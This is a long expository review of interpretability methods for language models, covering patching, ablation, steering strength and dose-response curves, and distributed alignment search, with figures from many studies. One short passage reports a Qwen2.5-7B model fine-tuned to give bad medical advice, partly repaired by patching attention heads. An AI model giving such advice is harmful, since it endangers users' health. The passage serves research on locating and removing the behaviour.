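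*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often describe a successful patch as having found "the" mechanism, when other sets of components might work equally well. Using both patching and ablation helps, but their results can differ widely in a redundant network. According to *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), a patch's effect depends on how much a carrier differs between the two inputs, while an ablation's effect depends on how much the carrier contributes on the receiving input. Without further assumptions, neither quantity limits the other. In one trained network, patching a single site pushed the output past that of the source run, yet ablating the same site left most answers correct. Similarly, in Network B, one active carrier is enough to produce the behavior, and removing one carrier has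 no effect.

### What changes the count

The number of places a researcher reports can depend on the metric. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is −4 in the corrupted run and +4 in the clean run. Four places each contribute a quarter of the gap. Patching one place raises the logit difference by 2, or 25% of the gap, but raises the probability of the right answer from 1.8% to 11.9%, about a tenth of the gap in probability. If the researcher records only which answer is ahead, the result doesn't change until three places are patched. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) favor the logit difference over probability or the logit of the right answer alone.

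Patching can reveal only places where the two runs differ, so the choice of corruption affects what it finds. In the IOI sentence about Mary and John, replacing the second "John" with a new name removes the repetition the model uses to rule out John. Replacing "Mary" keeps the repetition but changes the answer, so it exposes heads that carry different information. Some researchers corrupt a run by adding random noise to the vectors for the input words. Zhang and Nanda worry that the results may be illusory because the model never saw such noise in training.

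The number of positions that must be patched together depends partly on the input's wording. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) patch between two versions of a movie review that differ in an adjective and a verb. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the layer-2 activation at either word moves the answer about half as far as replacing the whole layer. Two positions matter because the review expresses the sentiment twice. At the last layer the count is always one, because the activation at the last position determines the next token. A count of positions therefore means little without knowing the layer.

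Researchers sometimes patch a window of several adjacent layers, which can make a location look more important than it is. Zhang and Nanda suggest that a joint patch may stop corrupted information from re-entering between the patched layers, which a single-layer patch can't do. They recommend trying single layers first.

Testing places one at a time also misses interactions. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect usually credited to one component includes a term that depends on the state of other components. In the IOI circuit, this term hides some components and exaggerates the effects of others. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much single-site patching can miss when the output is a polynomial of degree at most three in the activations at several sites. For sites with affine connections,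 it can't detect 30.0% of the dimensions of this class of polynomials with two sites, or 71.4% with five. Counting terms gives the same figures. With two sites, a and b, three of the ten terms contain both variables (ab, a²b and ab²), and with five sites, 40 of the 56 terms contain more than one variable.

### A task spread over the prompt

In in-context learning, a model infers a task from demonstrations in its prompt. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* studies this in Llama-3.2-3B with eight simple tasks, such as writing a word in capitals or writing it twice. The researchers averaged the model's activations over ten prompts, each with five demonstrations of one task, and put the averages into prompts that demonstrated another task. The transfer rate is the share of tests in which the model then performed the first task.

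At the last token of the demonstrations, a probe identified the task with 100% accuracy from layer 4 onward. Replacing the activation at that token never transferred the task at any of the 28 layers. But when the researchers replaced every demonstration token at layer 8, in 96% of 50 tests the model wrote words in capitals instead of repeating them. Replacing only the demonstrations' outputs had this effect in 94% of tests, and replacing only their inputs never did.

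Those figures come from one pair of tasks. Over all 56 ordered pairs, the mean success rate was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%, mostly with ten tests per pair. One of the seven transferred the capitals task into prompts about doubling numbers and succeeded every time, but the model may only have copied its input, since numbers have no capital form. Transfer also depended on format, and failed completely between writing a word in capitals and writing it in capitals followed by a period. The paper concludes that the activations encode output templates, spread over the demonstrations, more than they encode abstract tasks.

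For three of the pairs that transferred well, the researchers varied how many of the roughly 19 output positions they replaced.

| Output positions replaced | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All (about 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean transfer rate | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 90% |

The paper interprets this jump as evidence that redundancy is low and each position contributes something necessary. This conflicts with its own finding that adding noise at the last demonstration token did not affect accuracy at any layer, which shows that the model can do without the information at that token.

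The jump could also occur if every output position holds a full copy of the task and later layers follow the majority. Switching the task would then require replacing at least 10 of 19 copies, even though one copy would be enough if the other positions held no task information. The experiment tried no number between 10 and 19, so the real threshold may be not far above a majority. A simple majority vote doesn't explain why activations from prompts with three demonstrations gave no transfer, while those from prompts with five gave 93%. But differences in prompt length may also have put the patched activations in the wrong places. The table therefore doesn't show whether each position holds a portion of the task or a copy of it.

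### One vector that evokes a task

Earlier experiments had found that patching a single vector could be enough. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models demonstrations such as "Apple → Red", followed by a dummy query and an arrow. They saved the residual stream at the final arrow in a middle layer and patched it into a prompt that contained only a new query and an arrow. Across 18 tasks, the patched prompt kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting, while the unpatched prompt reached 10–20%.

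*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) built a similar vector from attention heads. Todd, Li and colleagues denoised each head separately to find the ones that most helped the model recover the right answer. In GPT-J they chose 10 of the 448 heads, averaged each head's output over prompts for one task, and summed the averages. Adding this function vector at the last token raised average accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts without demonstrations.

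Competition between tasks could explain why patching failed in Llama-3.2-3B but worked in these studies. Hendel's and Todd's teams patched prompts with no demonstrations, whereas the Llama prompts still contained demonstrations of another task, so one patched position would have to outweigh all the unpatched ones. Todd's team also tested prompts whose demonstrations had shuffled labels, and the function vector raised accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%. But shuffled demonstrations don't favor a rival task, and they may help by showing the expected format.

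Hendel and colleagues ran a better test. They left demonstrations of task A in the prompt and patched in the vector for task B. The model performed task B in 77%, 78% and 95% of cases for the three pairs of tasks they tried. So a patch at one position can work even when the prompt demonstrates another task.

That leaves the choice of position. Hendel and colleagues patched the last token, from which the model predicts its answer. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* tested the last demonstration token, a separator and the first query token one at a time, but not the last token of the prompt. Replacing the first query token also overwrites the word the model is supposed to work on, so a failure there would be unsurprising under any encoding. The null result shows that patching any one of those positions is not enough, which doesn't contradict the earlier work.

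Small transformers give similar evidence. The models in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) learned to predict sequences in which the next state depends on a hidden table of probabilities. When the researchers patched in a task vector that disagreed with the rest of the context, the models' predictions matched the table the vector indicated.

### From many positions to one

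The two sets of results are consistent if the demonstrations each hold information about the task in earlier layers and attention later gathers it at the last token. *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found this order in LLaMA-7B when the task was to name a country's capital. Patching the answer positions of the demonstrations worked best in earlier layers, and patching the last token in later ones.

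Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined how the gathering works in Gemma-2-2B. They blocked attention so that the last token could read only the query and demonstration i, and recorded the resulting function vector v_i. They then fitted the vector from the full prompt as a weighted sum,

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_n v_n,

using the same weights for a whole batch of prompts. The sum explained at least 87.5% of the variance on average and had most of the full vector's effect on new prompts. When some demonstrations fitted several tasks, the heads paid more attention to those that fitted only one.

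This resembles the toy networks that add up their carriers. Before the sum, the code has as many parts as there are demonstrations, but after it, one patch can replace the total. An experimenter could therefore correctly report either "many places" or "one place" for the same model and task, depending on the layer.

Some tasks may not reduce to one vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector acts like a single representative demonstration. If so, it should fail on rules that no single example can convey. Zheng and colleagues tried such rules, such as answering 1 if a string has more than five characters and 0 otherwise. On strings containing only the letters a and b, ordinary prompting scored 0.78, patching the answer positions scored 0.66, and patching an averaged task vector scored 0.61. Guessing would score 0.50.

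They conclude that no task vector exists for such rules, but the results don't justify so strong a claim. On a rule about whether a digit is at least 5, the averaged task vector scored 0.62, the answer positions scored 0.60, and ordinary prompting scored 0.64. The gap between changing one place and changing many is small in these tests, and neither always scores higher.

### An agent's map and a fine-tuned model

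*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the agent study described earlier, also found a readable representation, but its patches failed. GPT-OSS-20B had to move through a grid toward a goal. A small neural network identified the contents of the grid's cells from the model's activations with about 70% accuracy. It found the goal's cell in at least 83% of cases, though it often marked neighboring cells as the goal too.

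For the patching tests, the researchers moved the agent or the goal so that no action was optimal in both versions of the grid. They patched four sets of tokens (the whole grid, the changed cells, and the boundaries before and after the model's written reasoning) at layers 7, 15 and 23. The action changed only when they patched all layers together. In a control where the same action was optimal in both versions, patching never changed the action in 144 runs, so the patches weren't simply breaking the model.

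The researchers infer that no single tested layer holds the information behind the action, and consider the results consistent with a code distributed across layers. But replacing the whole of any one layer would have to change the action, so the failed patches must have left part of the layer unchanged. The patches to the grid, for example, didn't replace the activations at later tokens, which by layer 7 may already have contained the relevant information from the original grid. Patching the grid at every layer prevents this, because any information that later tokens receive from the grid then comes from the new one. That would explain the result even if the map were not split across layers.

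An informal experiment suggests that patching many attention heads can repair a behavior that editing one direction can't. The experiment used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that was fine-tuned to give bad medical advice and answered 3 of 36 questions safely. Copying the outputs of 17 attention heads from the original model raised this to 27, close to the original model's 30, while removing a single direction raised it to only 10. This is consistent with the behavior being spread over several heads. But the two edits aren't equivalent, because the patch supplies the original model's activations for each question, while removing a direction adds no new information. The experiment also used one training run and a language model as the judge, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

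### Success through an inactive pathway

A patch along one direction can succeed through a pathway that the network never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden neurons. The first, h₁, copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. The third, h₃, copies the input and passes it to the output. With suitable weights, the output is 2h₂ + h₃.

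On an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. On an input of 3, they are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. Suppose we patch from the second run into the first along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally. The runs differ by 2 in h₁ and don't differ in h₂, but the patch splits the difference equally between the two neurons, so the hidden values become (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for an input of 3. The patch used a difference in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to activate h₂, which is normally silent.

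Replacing both h₁ and h₂ completely gives (3, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1, so this edit fails even though it contains the successful edit to one direction. It fails because patching along the remaining direction in the pair, h₁ minus h₂, lowers the output by 2, which cancels the rise of 2 from the other direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole in any network. One part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. This applies to the CausalGym result in which one trained direction had more effect than the entire vector.

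Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and patching along what remains. In the toy network this leaves h₂, which is zero in both runs, so the patch has no effect, which reveals the illusion. If the patch still works after the removal, that is evidence against an illusion. One can also check how much the remaining part varies across ordinary inputs.

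Wu and colleagues disputed this account in a 2024 reply. They argued that reasonable explanations can also count as illusions under the same definition, and that the cases in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. The arithmetic of the toy network still holds, so a successful patch along one direction needs a further check before it can support a claim about what the network normally does. The toy network doesn't show how often trained models contain such pathways.

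### Where a signal is and where an edit works

Even when patching or ablation locates a signal correctly, the best place to change the behavior may be elsewhere. Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that the layer where a language model seems to hold a fact need not be the layer where editing the fact works best. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, found a similar mismatch for repetition loops in Google's Gemma 4 models. In one such loop, a model listing the 88 constellations was mostly correct up to number 47 and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41.

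They recorded a looping answer from the smallest model, E2B, and disabled the attention or MLP output of each layer in turn. The probability of the next word in the loop changed most at layers 13 to 15. Yet the most effective edit was to two neurons in layers 10 and 12, reversing the sign of one neuron's output and tripling the other's. Unlike a patch, this edit changes the weights permanently.

The mismatch probably arises partly because the ablations tested which layers promote the next word once a loop has begun, while the edits had to keep whole answers from entering a loop. Sampling may also contribute. When Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the search on six looping answers per model, the strongest layer never matched the one they had originally chosen.

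The number of edited neurons also varied widely. In E2B, changing one neuron was enough to stop the loops on the prompts used for the search. The edits to two larger models, E4B and 31B, changed 3 and 1,062 neurons, respectively. Across all four models in the study, the selected edits reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 answers on new prompts and random seeds. Lazaridis and colleagues didn't show that any of these sets is the smallest possible, so the counts don't establish that 31B encodes looping far more diffusely than E4B does. When E2B reasoned before answering, random edits of the same size did not do clearly worse than the selected one, so the low count in that setting is weak evidence that those particular neurons encode the loop.

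## Steering: how strong a push is needed

Steering adds a vector v, scaled by a strength α, to an activation h, usually the residual stream at one layer: h′ = h + αv. The researcher raises α until the intervention works, and the measure of difficulty is the length of αv rather than the number of places patched.

The most common way to get the steering vector v is to take a difference of means, which is the average activation over inputs that show the behavior minus the average over inputs that don't. Researchers can also use gradient descent to learn a vector that produces the desired output when added, or take the direction of a single feature from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

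A dose-response curve plots how strongly the behavior appears against α. The threshold strength is the smallest α at which the behavior meets a stated criterion, such as refusal on a particular prompt or on half the prompts in a set.

### What the threshold measures

Suppose the behavior appears when some score crosses zero, and on the current input the score falls short by a margin m. If the score is roughly linear in h nearby, with gradient w, adding αv raises it by α(w·v). The threshold is therefore

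α = m / (w·v).

Suppose m = 4, the gradient w has length 2, and the steering vector v has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with w. Then w·v = 1 and the threshold is 4. If the later layers were twice as sensitive to the activation, w·v would be 2 and the threshold would fall to 2. Keeping the original layers but pointing v along w would also lower the threshold to 2. The stored signal in h is the same in all three cases, so the threshold depends on the later layers and the choice of vector as well as on how the signal is stored.

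This example holds the margin at 4 while the reader's sensitivity doubles. That makes sense for producing a behavior, since the concept is absent from h and the margin comes from something else, such as the lead of the model's default answer. When the goal is to remove a behavior, the margin can grow with the sensitivity. Suppose the score is w·h, the gradient w has length 2, and h extends 2 units along w. The margin is then 4, and a push of length 2 against w cancels it. Doubling the length of w doubles both the margin and the effect of each unit of push, so the threshold stays at 2. Here, the threshold measures the size of the stored signal, but only if the steering vector is perfectly aligned with w and nothing else contributes to the score.

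The toy networks show that even an exact measurement of the push's size would leave the form of the encoding open. Here a push can change each carrier by any amount, and its size is its Euclidean length. To produce the behavior from zero, network A needs its only carrier raised to 1, and network B needs any one of its four full copies raised to 1, so each needs a push of length 1. Network D needs all four of its partial carriers raised by 0.5, which is also a push of length √(4 × 0.5²) = 1. The minimum push is therefore the same for a single carrier, a redundant code and a distributed code. Network C, which differs from D only in its readout's threshold, needs a push of only 0.5.

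### The length of the vector and of the activation

The threshold value of α depends on the length of v, so making v ten times longer divides the threshold by ten. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, therefore scaled vectors from different datasets to length 1 before comparing the lowest α at which each one flipped a prompt. Comparing layers or models also requires dividing the size of the push by the length of h, which gives the relative change ρ described earlier.

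The length of h matters because a transformer rescales the residual stream before passing it to each component. If v is perpendicular to h, a push of relative size ρ multiplies everything that was already in the stream by 1/√(1 + ρ²) after rescaling. The original content shrinks to 71% of its size at ρ = 1 and to 32% at ρ = 3. A strong push therefore weakens all the other signals as well as adding its own, and a behavior may disappear only because the signals it depends on became weaker.

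*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proved that as the steering strength α grows without bound, a steered transformer's logits approach values that depend on the steering vector v and not on the prompt. At much smaller strengths, the activations already lie outside the range produced in training, and the later layers' response to them may have little to do with how the network normally uses the direction. A threshold found at such strengths is weak evidence about encoding, even if the output looks right.

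### Dose-response curves

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derived the shape of the curve for difference-of-means vectors in a simplified language model, where a concept is a set of tokens. The probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve. Most tokens first become more likely and then less likely, with tokens outside the target concept peaking earlier than tokens inside it. The model's prediction loss grows with α² for small pushes, so doubling a small push roughly quadruples the increase in loss. Eleven real language models mostly showed the same patterns, although some produced strings of punctuation at certain strengths.

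A token's probability can rise and then fall as a push gets stronger, so a moderate push can meet a criterion that a stronger one fails. The same can happen with whole behaviors. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits of an agent. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with α until the output suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, medium strengths made performance worse and high strengths produced a new, stable behavior. For persistence and risk calibration, the push only suppressed the model's habit of asking the user, and no strength replaced it with another action. The push needed to produce those two traits with these vectors was therefore infinite, although a probe predicted risk calibration from the activations slightly better than it predicted deference.

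At α = 3, the output stayed coherent with the autonomy vector but not with the deference vector. The study concludes that coherence depends on the direction of a push as well as its size. But size alone could explain the difference, because the autonomy vector had a length of 10.6 and the deference vector 28.5, which made the pushes about 32 and 86 long.

The threshold can also shift when only the surrounding text changes. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) added the same refusal-inducing vector while a model answered chat questions and while it worked as an agent with tools, then estimated the half-maximal dose, at which the vector has half its full effect.

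| Model | Half-maximal dose in chat | Half-maximal dose as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 |

Each model's doses are in different units, so they can only be compared within a row. In Gemma, the agent needed 62% of the chat dose. The increase in Llama is less certain because it is no longer clearly above zero without the highest doses. The weights and the vector are the same within each row, so the differences in dose must come from the activations the vector is added to and how later layers respond to them.

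Pinto also showed that such comparisons need more than one dose. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector's effect on the agent was ten times its effect in chat at one dose and 0.84 times at another. Measurements at a single dose can't distinguish a change in potency (how small a dose works) from a change in efficacy (how large the effect can get).

### Flat regions around activations

The threshold formula assumes that the score changes steadily with the push, but trained transformers often respond in a more step-like way. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the activation after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output hardly changed within large regions but changed sharply at their boundaries. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.

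Inside a flat region, the gradient at the starting point predicts the threshold poorly. For example, if w·v is 0.01 there and the margin is 4, the formula gives a threshold of 400. But if the score jumps at a boundary 3 units away, the true threshold is about 3.

The distance to the boundary depends on the direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at an early layer toward a chosen direction, keeping their length fixed. They measured the plateau-breaking angle, their term for the rotation at which activations near the end of the network have moved by a set amount. They then compared this angle for pure directions, such as the difference of means for gender or wealth, and for mixtures of two pure directions.

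Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim summarize the comparison in an exponent p. After adjusting for the network's sensitivity to each pure direction, p = 2 means that the network responds only to the overall size of the push, and a larger p means that a mixture needs a larger push than either pure direction. The median p was 2.30 for difference-of-means directions, 2.19 for sparse autoencoder features and 2.02 for random directions. They take these results as evidence that the network corrects small errors while staying responsive to the directions it uses for features.

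The effect on the push needed is small. For two directions with equal thresholds, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's model implies that an even mixture needs a sideways displacement 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure direction does. With p = 2.30, that is about 5% more. In a toy network whose true features were known, p was between 3 and 3.4, which corresponds to 12–15% more. If candidate directions in language models only approximate the true features, the real difference there may be larger than 5%. They also warn that the flat regions could have another cause, such as a general robustness to unnatural activations, and that searching for directions with a high p turned up some that didn't behave like features.

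Later layers can also shrink a push after it has been added. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the part of the activation along an injected vector decayed roughly exponentially over the following layers. The paper uses this to help explain why injections in late layers had no effect on the output. That explanation is incomplete, because an injection in an early layer passes through more layers and should shrink more. But the decay means the push that reaches the readout can be much smaller than the one the researcher applied. When it is, the measured threshold overstates the push needed at the readout.

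### Inputs that move the wrong way

The threshold also varies between inputs, and for some inputs no positive strength works. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two chat models on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as willingness to be corrected. They measured the logit of the answer showing the trait minus the logit of the other answer at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line, whose slope they call steerability. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the inputs, so increasing the strength made the intended answer less likely for those inputs.

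*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found the same on 36 datasets. Steering moved about a third of all samples the wrong way, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

In the formula, an input moves the wrong way when w·v is negative, which can happen because the steering vector is an average. Suppose going from the unwanted answer to the wanted one changes the activation along one axis by +3 on half the inputs and by −1 on the other half. The mean difference is +1, so the vector pushes the second half away from the wanted answer. Consistent with this, Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better on datasets where the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. It also worked better where the vector's direction separated the two kinds of activation cleanly.

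Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering is unreliable when a straight direction poorly approximates a nonlinear representation. Tan and colleagues suggest that a dataset may also mix several behaviors that the model treats as separate, each of which might have its own good direction. Some of the variation was unrelated to the behavior. Models were easier to steer toward the wanted answer when it had a particular label, "A" or "B", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they built the vectors.

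A vector that steers well isn't necessarily the direction the network uses. Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same behavior from seven styles of prompt. The vectors steered about equally well, but the cosine between them was sometimes as low as 0.07. This is possible because, in the formula, only the component of v along w affects the threshold. Two unit vectors that each have a cosine of 0.5 with w have the same threshold, even if they are perpendicular to each other.

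### Searching for the smallest effective change

Some methods search directly for a small intervention instead of fixing a direction and increasing α. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, multiply existing activations by learned numbers:

h′ = h(1 + βa).

Here a is a single number for each layer and token position, and β sets the strength and sign of the whole intervention. Training rewards flipping the model's choice between two answers, one way when β is positive and the other way when it is negative. It penalizes changes to other tokens' probabilities. It also penalizes large values of a, which pushes most of them toward zero.

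Scaling activations by one number per layer and token takes 48 × 19 = 912 numbers for a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Using a separate steering vector at each of those places takes 1,459,200 numbers, because each vector has 1,600 coordinates. On the IOI task and on questions where the prompt contradicts a known fact, scaling flipped the answers about as well as the vectors did, disturbed other tokens no more, and usually needed far fewer nonzero parameters.

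Using only 912 numbers doesn't make the edit small, because each one rescales all 1,600 coordinates of an activation. But scaling can only strengthen, weaken or reverse a signal already there, whereas an added vector can introduce one that the network never computed. Successful scaling is therefore better evidence that the network's activations already carry the information the answer depends on. The learned vectors were also harder to interpret, because their directions differed between training runs. The places where training changed the activations' length most were more consistent between runs.

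*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* looks for a small set of neurons in the attention heads and gives each one its own push. When the researchers varied one neuron at a time in Llama-3.2-3B on English-to-French translation, the logit of the right word did not change in proportion to the push. Some neurons that a linear estimate had ranked among the most helpful made the right word less likely. Neurons also interacted across layers, and the best strengths for two interacting neurons could differ, so a single direction with a single strength can't make these adjustments.

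Allowing for them raised accuracy considerably. Over 12 tasks and three models, a repeated search for 64 neurons and their individual strengths reached average accuracies between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model and type of task. Choosing 64 neurons by the linear estimate and scaling them all by one factor gave between 0.53 and 0.74. The function vectors described earlier gave between 0.33 and 0.63 at their best layer in the two models where the researchers could apply them. The search and the function vectors differ in more than sparsity, because the search optimizes the neurons to produce right answers, whereas a function vector is an average of the heads' normal outputs.

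The neurons found this way may not store the task. When the researchers used the method to make Gemma-2-9B write about each of 150 concepts, with 256 neurons per concept, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets. Because these neurons help evoke both grammatical patterns and scientific topics, they are probably part of a general mechanism for turning a concept into text. The rest of each set was more specific, and related concepts tended to share neurons. A count of 256 therefore includes neurons used to express the concept as well as those that encode it.

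### When steering works and ablation doesn't

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to study how Gemma-3-4B represents its default Assistant and the characters it plays. For example, adding one early feature made the characters refer to themselves as an AI. But in a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behavior already known to be tied to it.

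Two reasons have been suggested why the behavior is easy to produce by steering but hard to remove by ablation. First, the autoencoder may have split one representation over several features, or several features may repeat the same information, so the others remain after one is ablated. Second, the model may also hold the information at more than one token and recover it from there. Steering still works in these cases because it adds a signal, which the other copies of the information don't block.

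Redundancy fits this pattern, but Danilov and colleagues did not report how often the ablations failed, or test whether ablating a whole group of related features succeeds. The two interventions also differ in size. The team steered at every token with twice the highest activation a feature reached anywhere in their data. If a feature's highest activation is 10 and its value on some input is 4, ablation moves the activation by 4 and steering moves it by 20. As with doses in ablation, the larger change could have an effect when the smaller one does not, even if the network stores the information only once.

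Pushes of this size often change the output visibly, whatever their direction. Danilov and colleagues tested 50 random directions of similar strength at each of three layers. At the earliest layer, 36 of the 50 passed the test for a consistent effect, which required the same change in at least 10 of 12 outputs for two or more groups of prompts. No random direction at any layer evoked the Assistant as the selected features did. The control therefore supports the claim that those features are related to the Assistant, but it also shows that a consistent change in the text is not enough to support such a claim.

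### Recovery while the push continues

A model can also counteract a push in the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while adding an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature at every generated token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began to write about standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly relevant explanation.

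The steering strength for each feature was set so that first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100 for relevance. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%, while the four smaller models improved in less than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. These figures include only recoveries that the model announced in words, not any silent ones.

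Much of this self-correction is a reaction to the off-topic text rather than to the altered activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an answer that had already gone off topic, it tried to correct itself in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. With steering on, it tried in 2–3% of cases, and about half of those attempts succeeded. But having on-topic text in the context doesn't fully explain how the model stays on topic after a correction. Under the same steering, the text after the model's own correction improved 2.1 times as much as the text after an equally long on-topic passage that the researchers supplied.

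Ablating 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, so part of the resistance depends on components that may be unrelated to the steered concept. Resistance also depends on the prompt. When McKenzie and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, successful recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. A researcher who judged steering by the finished answer would find it harder to evoke body positions with that sentence in the prompt, even though the model's weights and the feature's direction are the same.

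A high steering threshold alone does not show that a behavior is deeply encoded, in the sense of being stored in many places or built into much of the network. We can partly test the other explanations. Before steering, we can measure the margin, which is how far the model is from showing the behavior on the prompts being tested. We can then use small pushes to measure how sensitive the score is to v, and activations in later layers to measure how much of the push survives. Suppose one behavior needs a push of length 8 and another a push of length 4. If their margins are 8 and 4 logits, and each unit of push moves either score by one logit, the margins account for the whole difference.

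## Causal abstraction: how complex the alignment map must be

Causal abstraction requires a theory of what the network computes, whereas ablation, erasure, patching and steering can all succeed without one. The theory consists of a proposed algorithm and an alignment map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The difficulty of an intervention here includes both how many coordinates a variable takes up after the map is applied and how complex the map has to be.

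### Swapping one variable

A common test case is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, and the right answer is the truth value of

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (V₁) and whether the second pair matches (V₂), then outputs whether V₁ and V₂ are equal.

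An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on a base input but sets one variable to its value on a source input. Suppose the base is (A, B, C, C), where V₁ is false and V₂ is true, and the source is (D, D, E, F), where V₁ is true and V₂ is false. The algorithm outputs false on both. Copying V₁ from the source into the base run makes both variables true, so the output becomes true. If a network uses this algorithm, copying the part of its activations that holds V₁ should also change its answer to true. Copying the whole layer would produce the source's answer, which is false. With two possible answers, chance would give an interchange intervention accuracy of about 50%.

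In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a network with three hidden layers on this task, using a random vector for each object. They also tested two alternative algorithms. One stores only V₁ and does the rest in a single step, and the other stores only the identity of the first object. All three algorithms give the right answer on every ordinary input, so only interventions can distinguish them.

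### Searching for a rotation

The simplest alignment assigns each variable its own neurons. This can fail even on a tiny network, as Geiger and colleagues show with one that computes "p and q" from two inputs of 0 or 1. Its two neurons are

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it outputs true if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Take the base p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = 1, q = 1. Copying p from the source should make the answer true. But copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below the threshold, because h₁ carries only part of p. The two neurons are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If one rotates them back, copies the first coordinate and restores the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is true.

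Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation in a trained network. It rotates the activations from the base and source runs with a matrix R, replaces a block of k coordinates in the base with those from the source, rotates back and lets the network finish:

h′ = R⁻¹[(I − P)R h_base + P R h_source],

where I is the identity matrix and P keeps the k chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. Gradient descent adjusts R so that the network's answer after each swap matches the algorithm's prediction. The network's own weights stay fixed. In the original method the researcher tries several values of k by hand, whereas *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the size of the block along with the rotation.

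The results for layers of 16 neurons were as follows. The accuracies are for the training data, from the best of three runs.

| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1, k = 1 | Layer 1, k = 2 | Layer 1, k = 8 | Layer 2, k = 8 | Layer 3, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 88% | 97% | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| First equality only | 85% | 85% | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of first object | 51% | 50% | 52% | 53% | 51% |

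For the algorithm with both equalities, a search over groups of neurons in the first layer reached only 60%, so the rotation matters, and one direction per variable accounts for most of the improvement. The extra seven directions are harder to interpret. Each equality may occupy several dimensions, but a larger block also gives the search more freedom, because choosing a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space means setting k(d − k) numbers. When d is 16, that is 15 numbers for k = 1 and 64 for k = 8.

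The table also suggests that the search can miss good rotations. With k = 8, the blocks for V₁ and V₂ fill the whole layer and give 100% accuracy. Swapping only the V₁ block tests the algorithm that stores V₁ alone, so a rotation with about 100% accuracy should exist for that algorithm too, but the search found one with 90%.

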